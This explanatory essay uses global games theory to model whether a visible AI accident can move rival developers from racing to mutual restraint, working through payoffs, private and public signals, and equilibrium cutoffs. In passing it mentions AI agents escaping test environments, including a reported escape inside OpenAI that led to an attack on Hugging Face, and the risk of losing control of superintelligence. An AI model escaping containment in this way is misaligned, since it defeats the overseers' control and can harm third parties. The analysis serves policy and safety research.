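# Accidents as Public Signals: When a Visible AI Failure Can Move Rival Developers to Mutual Restraint

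## Why restraint can depend on what rivals expect of each other

In an AI race, two or more developers, which may be companies or states, each try to build more capable AI systems before the others do, and each gives up some caution for speed. A developer may think the pace too dangerous and still keep it up, because slowing down alone could hand the lead to a rival. Its choice depends on how dangerous it believes racing is and what it expects the rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can model such situations as *global games*, in which the players are unsure about the stakes and therefore about each other. The theory of global games offers a way to think about AI accidents, meaning unintended harmful events that AI systems cause and that reveal something about the danger. An accident that everybody sees can change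 a developer's belief about the danger and, at the same time, its expectation of what the rival will do.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which a government's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one instead, an outcome it considers no better than losing control. A government that cares most about its own survival will build, since 10% is less than 20%. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would hold back, even though the risk of losing control would still be 10%.

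### Two games that look alike

Take two developers with two actions each. A developer can *restrain*, meaning slow down for safety, or *race*, meaning develop at full speed, and it has to choose before it sees what the other does. Game theorists usually write a developer's payoffs, the numbers for how good each outcome is for it all things considered, with four letters:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
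|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | R | S |
| **Developer races** | T | P |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, T > R > P > S. A developer does better by racing than by showing restraint, whether its rival shows restraint (T > R) or races (P > S). This makes racing the *dominant* strategy. Both developers therefore race and get P, although both would prefer R, the payoff from mutual restraint.

In a *stag hunt*, R > T while P is still greater than S, so the best reply to restraint is restraint and the best reply to racing is racing. The name comes from a story by Rousseau, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to relations between states. Hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and one who runs after a rabbit gets a small meal and leaves the rest with nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will chase the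 rabbit. Jervis points out that voicing this doubt makes matters worse, because it gives the others a reason to doubt him. The game has two *Nash equilibria*, pairs of actions from which neither player gains by switching alone. These are mutual restraint and mutual racing, and each is self-fulfilling when both players expect it.

People who write about AI often assume that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. In the summer of 2026, when staff of the leading companies were petitioning for a coordinated slowdown, Axios wrote in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, since in both games slowing together is better than racing together (R > P), and racing together is better than slowing alone (P > S).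 The games differ only in whether a laboratory that was sure its rivals had slowed would still want to race (T > R). The petition's complaint that competitive pressure keeps any one laboratory from stepping back sounds more like a stag hunt, though a laboratory with T > R would have every reason to say the same thing.

Researchers also disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The research organisation RAND models it as one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects that case, arguing that racing raises the risks, that its rewards may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman prefer the stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They think a state would not build superintelligence if it believed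 its rival would not.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models the race as a game whose type depends on q, the probability that a side building superintelligence loses control of it. If neither side builds, both get 0. If one side builds alone, it gains W with probability 1 − q and the other side loses the same amount. With probability q, the builder loses control and both sides get D, a large negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so gains and losses cancel on average and each side's expected payoff is qD. Racing against a restrained rival therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W + qD, compared with 0 for restraint. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when that sum is positive and a stag hunt when it is negative, which happens once q exceeds W/(W + |D|).

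If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a risk of 10%. If the two are equally large, it comes at 50%. Hunter Ash, whose argument the post answers, had named a figure close to 50% as the minimum risk at which mutual restraint could work. The disagreement is therefore largely about the ratio of |D| to W. A commenter on the post observed that for an individual leader, the prize might include escape from ageing and death, which would raise both W and the switching point.

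### When the rival's choice matters

Actions are *strategic complements* when each player finds acting more attractive if the other acts too. Milgrom and Roberts, who trace the term to a 1985 paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, give the example of an arms race, in which an extra unit of arms is worth more to a country the more arms its enemy holds. For actions on a continuous scale, *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) gives the condition as a mixed second derivative, which means that a player's gain from doing a little more must not fall as the other player does more.

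With two actions the test is a comparison. The advantage of restraining over racing is R − T against a restrained rival and S − P against a racing one. Restraint is a strategic complement if R − T is larger than S − P, which rearranges to

P − S > T − R.

The loss from restraining alone must exceed the gain from racing alone. A stag hunt always meets this condition because the gain from racing alone is negative, but a prisoner's dilemma meets it only for some payoffs.

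In some models of the race, a developer's best choice in a given round doesn't depend on what it expects its rival to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses one-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Switching from safe to unsafe development gains a player 1.4 whether the rival is safe or unsafe, so reassurance about the rival would not change the player's best choice within a single round. Two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones, because P is greater than R, which makes the round a *Deadlock* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual safety gives the better result only over the whole race, once the private risk that builds up from unsafe play can exceed about 13%.

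### One number for the danger

Where the condition holds, the four payoffs reduce to a single number. Let c = (P − S) − (T − R). This is the *cost of lone restraint*: how much less restraint is worth when the rival races. Take c as the unit of measurement and define the *danger level*

θ = (R − T)/c,

the net gain from restraining when the rival restrains too. The advantage of restraint over racing is then θ if the rival restrains and θ − 1 if the rival races:

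| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | θ | θ − 1 |
| **Developer races** | 0 | 0 |

Morris and Shin (2000) begin their exposition in *Global Games* with this matrix, except that their players choose whether to invest. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, read in the order that fits their text, are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so c = 9 and θ = 8/9.

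The reduction keeps only the differences in payoff between a developer's own two actions. These are enough to work out what each developer will do, but not whether the two would be better off restraining together. For example, θ can be below 0 both in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would be better off, and in a Deadlock, where they would not.

A developer who gives probability p to the rival restraining expects an advantage from restraint of pθ + (1 − p)(θ − 1), which simplifies to θ − (1 − p). So it restrains when p is greater than 1 − θ. The more dangerous racing is, the less trust restraint requires:

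| θ | Advantage of restraint if rival restrains | Advantage if rival races | Trust needed (p) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 | no amount is enough | both race |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | above 70% | both race, or both restrain |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | above 30% | both race, or both restrain |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | none | both restrain |

Racing is dominant below 0, and restraint is dominant above 1, where a developer would slow down even if its rival raced at full speed. Between 0 and 1, the payoffs alone do not determine the outcome.

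Within that middle range, which equilibrium is *risk-dominant* depends on θ. In the two-player game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is best for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to choose either action. Setting p to one half shows that restraint is risk-dominant when θ > 1/2, so it is at 0.7 but not at 0.3. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a version for unequal players, which multiplies the two players' losses from departing alone from each equilibrium and compares the products. In the present notation, the condition for restraint becomes θ₁ + θ₂ > 1, so a developer with a lot to fear from the race can make up for one with less. Nothing obliges players to believe in even odds, but a theorem of van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gives another reason to use risk dominance. If each player sees the payoffs with a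 little private noise, then as the noise vanishes, rational players end up at the risk-dominant outcome.

The LessWrong model shows how far apart these boundaries can lie. Its payoffs give θ = 1 − (1 − q)W/(q|D|). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, θ is about −1.1 at a 5% risk, 0 at 10%, one half at 18% and two thirds at 25%. Between 10% and 18%, each developer would prefer to restrain if the other did, but racing is still the safer bet. θ reaches 1 only at a risk of 100%, because a developer whose rival is racing always gains something from its own chance of winning. The author adds that this changes if the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe. Joining the race then adds to the danger, and restraint can be dominant at risks well below 100%.

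The three ranges also appear in a model that does not reduce the race to one simultaneous choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that adjust their speed continuously and risk a shared disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of safety research. Among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, they find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria when it is intermediate, and only pacing is an equilibrium when it is high.

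Jervis's list of what makes cooperation more likely fits the formula well. It includes four changes to payoffs: increasing the gains from mutual cooperation, reducing the loss to a side that cooperates alone, reducing the gains from exploiting the other side, and making mutual defection worse for both. He also included anything that makes each side more confident that the other will cooperate, which changes p without changing any payoff.

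### What each side knows, and knows the other knows

Developers do not observe θ. They have evidence about it, and it matters who else has the same evidence.

A *private signal* is noisy evidence, seen by only one developer, about the danger level. Suppose an AI agent finds a way out of its test environment and staff stop it before it does any harm. The company tells nobody, but its managers raise their estimate of θ from 0.4 to 0.7. To restrain themselves, they now need to be only 30% confident that the rival will do the same, down from 60%. But the rival has seen nothing, and if the managers give it a 20% chance of restraining, they will keep racing.

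Suppose the rival has also had a near miss and kept quiet about it. Both developers know that racing is dangerous, but neither knows that the other knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls this *mutual knowledge*, as when every student in a class has privately heard that the teacher will be late. If one student says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the teacher, but they learn that the others know too. This makes it *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

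A *public signal* is noisy evidence that all developers see and know the others see, such as a break-in by AI agents that leads the news. The same events can be private first and public later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes of agents inside OpenAI to May 2026, and the company disclosed the resulting attack on the AI platform Hugging Face only in late July. It then becomes common knowledge that the accident happened, but the danger level stays uncertain, since one accident may be a fluke or the first of many, and rivals may read it differently.

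*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) shows that the higher layers of knowledge can, in principle, decide whether rivals cooperate. In its model, two countries get slightly noisy private evidence on whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Each may be certain that it is a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, and still both defect because doubt remains further up the chain. The result requires payoffs and signals that make defection a fairly safe bet, and no evidence in the model is ever strong enough to make cooperation dominant. Acharya and Ramsay treat the endless chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them. Morris and Shin draw the corresponding lesson for public news. When a central banker states the obvious, the market's apparent overreaction can be rational, because a trader who hears the statement also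 learns what other traders have heard.

An accident could work on developers in the same way. Suppose two developers both put the danger level at 0.4, and each gives the other a 50% chance of restraining. Restraint is then worth 0.1 less than racing, so both race. Then an accident makes the news, while laws, prices and market shares stay the same. Their estimates of the danger rise only to 0.45, but each now thinks the other is 65% likely to restrain, and restraint becomes worth 0.1 more than racing. Of that 0.2 change, 0.05 comes from the evidence about danger and 0.15 from what each developer expects of the other.

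But nothing so far explains the 65%. Each developer has to predict how the accident will affect what its rival does, while its rival does the same. Can an accident move two developers from mutual racing to mutual restraint through this reasoning, without changing anyone's material payoffs?

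## How private and public signals set the point at which a developer restrains

When the danger level θ is between 0 and 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both self-fulfilling, so an accident that moves developers from one to the other seems to require an unexplained change in expectations. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, trace this gap to the simplifying assumptions that the stakes are common knowledge and that each player is certain what the others will do. A global game drops both assumptions. Each developer has its own noisy evidence about θ and predicts the rival's choice by estimating what evidence the rival probably has.

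### Private signals alone

Suppose each developer sees a private signal x = θ + ε, where the error ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and is independent of the rival's error. Suppose also that before seeing x, the developers consider every value of θ equally likely. No probability distribution can be uniform over an infinite line, but Morris and Shin show that when the noise is small, other starting beliefs lead to nearly the same behaviour.

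A developer that sees x takes x as its estimate of θ. Two independent errors separate its signal from the rival's, so it expects the rival's signal to lie around x with a standard deviation of √2σ. Now let the rival follow a *threshold strategy*, which means that it restrains if its signal is above some cutoff k and races otherwise. The developer then gives the rival a probability of Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)) of racing, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The advantage of restraint is the danger level minus the probability that the rival races, so its expected value is

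x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

If both developers use the same cutoff k, a developer whose signal is exactly k thinks the rival's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. Restraint is then worth k − 1/2 more than racing. A developer at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two, so k = 1/2.

This proves only that a shared cutoff of 1/2 is an equilibrium. To show that there is no other, van Damme and Carlsson rule out dominated choices one round at a time, and Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, sets out the steps. A developer with a signal above 1 restrains even if it is sure the rival will race. Each developer knows this about the other, so the worst case for restraint is a rival that races at every signal up to 1 and restrains above it. If σ = 0.3, a developer with a signal of 0.9 estimates a 59% chance that the rival's signal is below 1. Restraint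 is therefore worth at least 0.9 − 0.59 = 0.31 more than racing, and the developer restrains. By the same reasoning, it restrains at every signal down to 0.73. The rival will then also restrain above 0.73, which makes restraint the better choice at somewhat lower signals too. The same argument works in the other direction from signals below 0, where a developer races whatever it expects the rival to do.

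| Round | Every developer restrains above | Every developer races below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two sides meet at 1/2, the risk-dominant point, for any σ above zero. Less noise only makes the chain of reasoning longer. At σ = 0.03, each round closes about a tenth of the remaining gap. So two developers may both know that θ is very close to 0.4, where mutual restraint would be an equilibrium if they knew θ exactly, and both still race. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, call this a "remote influence" of the extreme cases. As in Acharya and Ramsay's model, the doubt lies further up the chain of beliefs about beliefs, and neither developer itself believes that θ is below 0. According to Morris and Shin, van Damme later linked this effect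 of a small doubt to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks.

Developers don't have to reason through chains this long to behave as the theory predicts. Morris and Shin give a shortcut in which a developer estimates θ, assumes its rival is equally likely to restrain or not, and chooses the better action under that assumption. The assumption is usually wrong away from the cutoff (a developer with a signal of 0.9 should expect its rival to restrain), but it still leads to the right action.

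The general theorem of van Damme and Carlsson covers any game with two players and two actions, including games where the players have different payoffs and are unsure about all of them. As the noise vanishes, the shape of its distribution does not affect which equilibrium survives. This generality suits a race between two developers well, but the theorem also rests on assumptions about the evidence, and at least two of them could fail in an AI race.

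The deletion must be able to start at both the high and low ends of the range of danger levels. For it to start at the high end, both developers must consider it possible, however unlikely, that the danger level θ is above 1. The basic version of the LessWrong model rules this out. If everyone knows that θ stays below 1, the argument for restraint cannot start, and racing at every signal remains an equilibrium. The argument for racing still works because it starts from the low end.

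The private signals must also be about a danger that the developers share. Van Damme and Carlsson change Rousseau's story so that each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare. A hunter's sighting then carries no information about what the others have seen, so the chain of doubts doesn't form and both equilibria can survive. Likewise, if each of two developers has an independent 5% chance of some private temptation to race, mutual restraint remains an equilibrium at every danger level θ above 0.05, and mutual racing remains one at every level below 1. A near miss that reveals only that one company's test environment was badly built is closer to this case, while one that reveals how agents of a certain capability behave anywhere is evidence about the shared danger θ.

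With more than two developers, the cutoff depends on how many have to restrain. If the advantage of restraint rises in proportion to the share of rivals who restrain, Morris and Shin find that the cutoff stays at 1/2 for any number of players. If restraint is worthwhile only when every developer restrains, van Damme and Carlsson's result for n players translates into a cutoff of 1 − 1/n, or 0.8 with five developers. A developer right at the cutoff thinks its signal is equally likely to hold any rank among the n, so it sees only a 1/n chance that all the others have worse news. With more than two players, the cutoff can also depend on the shape of the noise, as in a three-player example by Carlsson that Morris and Shin cite.

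### Where the rival's beliefs enter once there is public evidence

Developers also have evidence in common, such as published evaluations, incident reports and the news. Let a single public signal stand for all of it: y = θ + η, where η is a normal error with standard deviation τ. The *precision* of a signal, one divided by the variance of its error, is 1/σ² for the private signal and 1/τ² for the public one. A developer's best estimate of the danger, m, weights the two signals by their precision:

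m = (σ²y + τ²x)/(σ² + τ²).

The variance of the private error multiplies y because noisier private evidence leaves more of the work to the public signal.

The rival forms its estimate the same way, from the same y and a private signal that the developer can't see. The developer expects that signal to be around m. Because the rival averages the signal with y, the developer expects the rival's estimate to be closer to y than its own. A developer that is more worried than the public evidence warrants will therefore expect its rival to be less worried than itself, and one that is less worried than the public evidence warrants will expect its rival to be more worried.

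To turn this into a probability, note that the rival has a lower estimate than the developer exactly when the rival's private signal is below m + (σ²/τ²)(m − y). From the developer's point of view, the rival's signal has mean m and variance

σ² + σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²),

which adds the rival's own error to what the developer still doesn't know about θ. Dividing the distance (σ²/τ²)(m − y) by the square root of that variance gives √γ(m − y), where

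γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

So the probability that the rival has the lower estimate is Φ(√γ(m − y)).

Let both developers restrain when their estimate is above a cutoff κ. A developer whose estimate is exactly κ expects the rival to race if the rival's estimate is lower, and it has to be indifferent. The condition for the cutoff is therefore

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)).

The developer at the margin estimates the danger to be equal to the probability that its rival races. Morris and Shin reach the same equation for depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a bank that may suffer a run.

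The number γ measures how much the gap between a developer's estimate and the public signal tells it about its rival. Its first factor is large when private signals are noisy and the public one is sharp, and its second factor only ever varies between 1/2 and 1. If γ is close to 0, the gap tells the developer nothing, the odds on the rival are even, and the cutoff returns to 1/2. For larger γ the cutoff moves against the public signal. When y is below 1/2 the cutoff is above 1/2, and when y is above 1/2 it is below. Alarming public evidence therefore makes developers restrain at estimates of the danger that would not otherwise have been enough. (The equation has exactly one solution for every y as long as γ is at most 2π, or about 6.3.)

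### An accident that moves the public signal

If σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, private evidence is more precise than public evidence. Each developer's estimate is then 74% its private signal and 26% the public one, and γ is 0.83. Before the accident, the public signal is a fairly reassuring 0.4. The accident raises it to 0.8. The example keeps τ fixed to isolate the effect of the news, although new public evidence would normally also make the public signal more precise.

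The solution of the equation is κ ≈ 0.56 at y = 0.4 and κ ≈ 0.34 at y = 0.8. One can check the first value by hand, since √0.83 × (0.557 − 0.4) is 0.143 and Φ(0.143) is 0.557. Setting m equal to κ and solving for x gives the private signal that puts a developer exactly at the cutoff, x = κ + (σ²/τ²)(κ − y), or 1.36κ − 0.36y with these numbers.

| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
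| Public signal y | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cutoff κ on the estimate of danger | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Private signal needed for restraint | 0.61 | 0.17 |

The private signal that a developer needs before it will restrain falls by 0.44. Part of that fall would happen even without a rival, because the public signal now provides some of the evidence of danger that previously had to come from the developer's own evidence. If the cutoff stays at 0.56 and only y changes, the private signal needed drops from 0.61 to 0.47. This *informational effect* is about a third of the total. The rest of the fall, from 0.47 to 0.17, is a *strategic effect*, which comes from expecting the rival to restrain.

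If the rival took no notice of the accident, the developer's requirement would fall only to 0.47. This first step is the informational effect, and all the later steps are strategic. The rival has seen the same news and also lowers its requirement to 0.47, so it is more likely to restrain at any given danger level. That makes restraint safer for the developer, which can now restrain at 0.37. The rival can reason the same way, and the requirement continues down through 0.30, 0.26 and 0.23 towards 0.17, with each step about two thirds as large as the one before.

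If both developers reasoned less thoroughly and stopped after the second step, the requirement would fall only to 0.37, giving a little over half of the full effect. The full effect also requires each developer to know how the other reads the accident, which in the model means common knowledge of σ, τ and the way the signals arise. Morris and Shin concede that this assumption is hard to defend literally, since the model was meant to avoid assuming common knowledge of θ. They defend the signals as a manageable way of generating rich beliefs about beliefs.

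Morris and Shin call the ratio of the total effect to the informational effect the *publicity multiplier*. Here it is about 3. Szkup (2020), in *Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change*, shows that it is a special case of a more general multiplier. In the games he studies, many players decide whether to attack an existing regime, such as a currency peg, which collapses if enough of them do. A change in any feature of the game has a direct effect, with beliefs about the outcome held fixed, and the multiplier enlarges this effect as players adjust to each other. The multiplier is always greater than 1 and is the same whichever feature changes. If this carries over to developers, other changes would be amplified as much as accidents are. A liability rule that made racing slightly less profitable would also set off rounds of adjustment, provided every developer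 knew about the rule and knew that the others did.

Some evidence for the strategic effect comes from advertising. Morris and Shin report work by Michael Chwe on the Super Bowl, where advertisers pay more per viewer than they do for smaller audiences. Super Bowl viewers know that a great many other people are seeing the same advertisement, which is worth paying for if customers want to buy what others buy. Chwe sorted products by whether their customers were likely to want this (the Apple Macintosh and beer, but not batteries) and found that the makers of products with such customers were the ones paying the premium. The test is indirect and the sorting relied on his own judgement, but the result is what one would expect if common knowledge had a value apart from the information itself.

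### The same evidence as a private near miss

Now suppose the accident stays private, as one company's near miss. For a fair comparison, let the near miss shift the company's estimate of the danger by 0.106, as much as the public accident would have. The company's private signal must rise by 0.144 to produce that shift.

For a developer that starts with a private signal of 0.4, the three situations look like this:

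| | Estimate of danger | Chance that the rival restrains | Advantage of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 29% | −0.31 |
| After a private near miss | 0.51 | 39% | −0.10 |
| After a public accident | 0.51 | 80% | +0.31 |

The developer holds the same view of the danger after either event, but it keeps racing after the near miss and restrains after the accident. This difference in its choice comes entirely from the middle column. These percentages follow from the signals and the equilibrium, whereas the probabilities in the earlier example of two developers at 0.4 were given.

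The near miss does raise the probability the developer assigns to the rival restraining, from 29% to 39%, because if the danger is greater than the developer thought, the rival's own evidence is probably worse than it thought too. But this effect is only informational. The private near miss can't change the rival's rule, and the developer knows that the rival still needs a private signal of 0.61 to restrain. A near miss of this size therefore leads a developer to restrain only if its private signal was already between 0.47 and 0.61, while the public accident does so for any developer with a signal between 0.17 and 0.61.

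Mutual restraint requires both developers to reach the point at which they restrain. Suppose the true danger level is 0.6. With the public signal at 0.4, each developer has a 48% chance of restraining, and since their errors are independent, both do so 23% of the time. A near miss at one company raises the chance that both restrain to 32%. If both have a near miss and neither knows of the other's, the chance rises to 45%. One public accident raises it to 85%, although neither developer learns more about the danger from the accident than it would from its own near miss.

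A developer that tells its rival about a near miss may not be believed. In most versions of the race, a developer gains from its rival's restraint even if it keeps racing itself (T > P), so it has a reason to report a frightening near miss whether or not one occurred, and the rival knows this. Morris and Shin, drawing on work by Baliga and Morris, show that unverified announcements can lead players to the best joint outcome when neither has this reason to misreport. When they do, there is no equilibrium in which both report truthfully and reach that outcome, although partly informative talk may still help. A visible accident avoids some of this problem because the rival doesn't have to take anyone's word that it happened.

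Few real events fit either case exactly. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *On the Sources and Value of Information*, argue that no information is truly private or truly public, in the sense of being common knowledge, and they rank signals by their *relative publicity*. A near miss that leaks to a few specialists, or an accident whose technical details only some laboratories understand, would presumably have an effect between those in the last two rows of the table. Morris and Shin similarly observe that a briefing moves financial markets more when hundreds of listeners hear it on a conference call than when clients receive it one at a time. By the same logic, an AI company's incident report would have less effect if the company sent it to each rival separately than if it sent it to all of them together, with every recipient named.

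### When private evidence is almost exact

The public signal has this much influence only because developers are unsure of their own evidence. Keep τ at 0.5, let the accident move y from 0.4 to 0.8 as before, and make the private signals more exact:

| Private noise σ | Cutoff κ before and after | Private signal needed before and after | Strategic share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 → 0.34 | 0.61 → 0.17 | 68% |
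| 0.1 | 0.51 → 0.46 | 0.52 → 0.45 | 77% |
| 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 91% |

As σ shrinks, γ goes to 0 and the cutoff approaches 1/2, whatever the public signal is. A developer with nearly perfect evidence gives the accident almost no weight in judging the danger. It also knows that its rival has nearly perfect evidence and will do the same, so it can no longer infer from the gap between its own estimate and y whether the rival is more or less worried. The result is the same as in the game with private signals alone. If the leading laboratories already understood the dangers of their systems very well, a public accident would change the decisions only of those already near the cutoff.

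The last column of the table moves in the opposite direction. The accident's total effect shrinks towards zero, but the informational part shrinks faster, so almost all of the remaining effect is strategic. Morris and Shin's formula implies that the publicity multiplier rises from about 3 to about 11 with these values of τ and σ, which contradicts their remark that it is very small in this limit. In Szkup's games, too, the direct effect goes to 0 and the multiplier grows without bound as private signals become exact.

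The public signal still affects the cutoff if it becomes more precise along with the private signal. Suppose that both kinds of noise shrink to zero, with σ equal to τ². The private signal is then so much more precise that developers ignore y when estimating the danger. But γ approaches 1/2 instead of 0, and raising y from 0.4 to 0.8 still lowers the cutoff from 0.54 to 0.38, because each developer uses y to guess whether its rival is slightly more or slightly less worried than it is.

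## When a public accident settles the outcome and when it leaves it open

An accident that raises the public signal y has a definite effect on developers only if the equation for their cutoff, κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)), has a single solution. It does in the example with σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5. If the public evidence is much more precise than in that example, the equation can have three solutions, and mutual racing and mutual restraint both become self-fulfilling, as they are when both developers know θ exactly. This is the main problem with the idea that accidents move rivals to cooperate, because the clearest accidents provide the most precise public evidence.

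### How precise is too precise

Suppose both developers use the cutoff κ, and take a developer whose estimate of the danger is exactly κ. For this developer, the advantage of restraint over racing is

v(κ) = κ − Φ(√γ(κ − y)),

and κ is an equilibrium cutoff where v(κ) = 0. Now raise κ slightly. The developer at the cutoff sees more danger, which adds to v one for one. But its estimate also lies further above the public signal, so its rival is more likely to be the less worried of the two and to race. The slope of v is therefore

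1 − √γ φ(√γ(κ − y)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal bell curve. That height is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If γ ≤ 2π, the slope is never negative, so v crosses zero only once. If γ > 2π, v falls when κ is near y, and for some values of y it crosses zero three times. At y = 1/2, for example, κ = 1/2 is always a solution. If v is falling there, it must cross zero once more on each side.

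The condition limits how precise public evidence can be before some values of y leave the outcome open:

| Private noise σ | Smallest public noise τ that guarantees a single outcome | Precision of private evidence relative to public evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.09 | 9.6 |

With σ = 0.3, private evidence has to be only slightly more precise than public evidence to keep the equilibrium unique. As developers' own evidence improves, it needs a larger lead. Hellwig (2002) gives the general rule in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*. As both kinds of noise vanish, the equilibria of the common-knowledge game return if the variance of the public signal falls faster than half the rate at which the private variance falls. If the private variance shrinks to a ten-thousandth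 of its original size, the public variance has to shrink only to below a hundredth. Public evidence can therefore be much less precise than private evidence and still bring back multiple equilibria.

### The same danger, measured more exactly

Take σ = 0.3 and an accident that leaves the public signal at 0.8, but with τ = 0.1. Perhaps investigators have published complete logs, and outside experts agree on what they mean. Then γ = 900 × 0.10/0.11 ≈ 818 and √γ ≈ 28.6. The equation has three solutions, which one can check by putting each back into the right-hand side:

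| Cutoff κ | √γ(κ − 0.8) | Φ of that number | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | −22.9 | almost 0 | both restrain, practically always |
| 0.834 | 0.97 | 0.834 | each restrains if its private signal is above 1.14 |
| almost 1 | 5.7 | almost 1 | both race, practically always |

This happens practically always because each developer's estimate now gives 90% of the weight to the public signal and only 10% to the private signal. To reach an estimate above 1, a developer would need a private signal above 2.8, which is more than six standard deviations from the value expected given the public evidence.

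The two outer solutions also make sense without the equation. At a danger level of 0.8, each developer does best to match its rival. Each knows that the other's estimate is close to 0.8, so whichever choice they expect from each other, both will make it. The middle solution is unstable. If each developer expected the other to use a slightly lower cutoff, each would want to go lower still, and their cutoffs would end up near 0.

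Racing drops out once y rises enough for the two upper solutions to merge and vanish. They merge where the slope of v is zero, which requires φ = 1/28.6 = 0.035. The bell curve has that height 2.21 standard deviations above its centre, where κ = Φ(2.21) ≈ 0.986. The equation then gives y = 0.986 − 2.21/28.6 ≈ 0.91. Above this value, only the cutoff near 0 remains. The model is symmetric, so restraint drops out when y falls below 0.09.

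Repeating the calculation for other values of τ, with σ still at 0.3, gives the range of public signals that leave both outcomes open:

| Public noise τ | γ | Both outcomes are self-fulfilling when y is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | (never) |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 43 | 0.29 and 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 818 | 0.09 and 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 14,000 | 0.03 and 0.97 |

So a public signal of 0.8 rules out mutual racing if τ = 0.2 but not if τ = 0.1, even though the second is better evidence of the same danger. The argument that rules out racing starts with developers whose estimate is above 1, who restrain whatever the rival does. Going by the public signal alone, a developer has about a 4% chance of being in this position when τ = 0.2. That makes its rival slightly more willing to restrain, which makes the developer more willing too, and so on. When τ = 0.1, the chance is about one in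 8 billion, and the argument can't start because everyone is too sure that the danger is close to 0.8. In the limit of perfect public evidence, according to Morris and Shin, either action is defensible whenever y and the developer's estimate are both between 0 and 1. A perfectly clear accident therefore forces restraint only if it shows a danger so great that developers would slow down even if their rivals didn't.

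The precision that keeps racing possible at 0.8 also makes restraint possible at 0.2. With private signals alone, two developers who face a danger of 0.2 will almost always race if the noise in those signals is small. After a public accident with τ = 0.1 and y = 0.2, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. Whether a very clear accident helps or hurts therefore depends on what would have happened without it and on which equilibrium the developers choose after it.

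### Three routes from an accident to restraint

If γ is at most 2π, there is only one cutoff, and an accident shifts it. Even a small rise in y makes each developer slightly more willing to show restraint, by an amount that can be calculated from the equations.

If γ is larger, an accident can remove the racing equilibrium only if it raises y above the range in the table. With τ = 0.1, both racing and restraint remain possible when y rises from 0.4 to 0.9, but only restraint remains if y rises further to 0.92.

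Inside that range, an accident can still lead to restraint by making restraint a *focal point*, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Each developer slows down because it expects its rival to do the same after the accident. The equations don't determine whether this happens, because the payoffs, signals and beliefs about the danger are the same in both equilibria, and only the developers' expectations of each other differ. Those expectations might come from precedent, an existing proposal, or whoever speaks first after the event. They might also favour racing, since developers that have raced through several earlier accidents have some reason to expect the same after the next one. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people coordinate even on public signals that carry no information about payoffs.

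If developers slow down after an accident, an observer may find it hard to tell which of these routes they took, but the route affects how long the restraint lasts. Restraint should last as long as the evidence of danger does if it rests on a unique cutoff or on the disappearance of the racing equilibrium. If it rests on a focal point, another conspicuous event, such as a rival's product launch, can end it by changing what the developers expect, even if nobody learns anything new about the danger.

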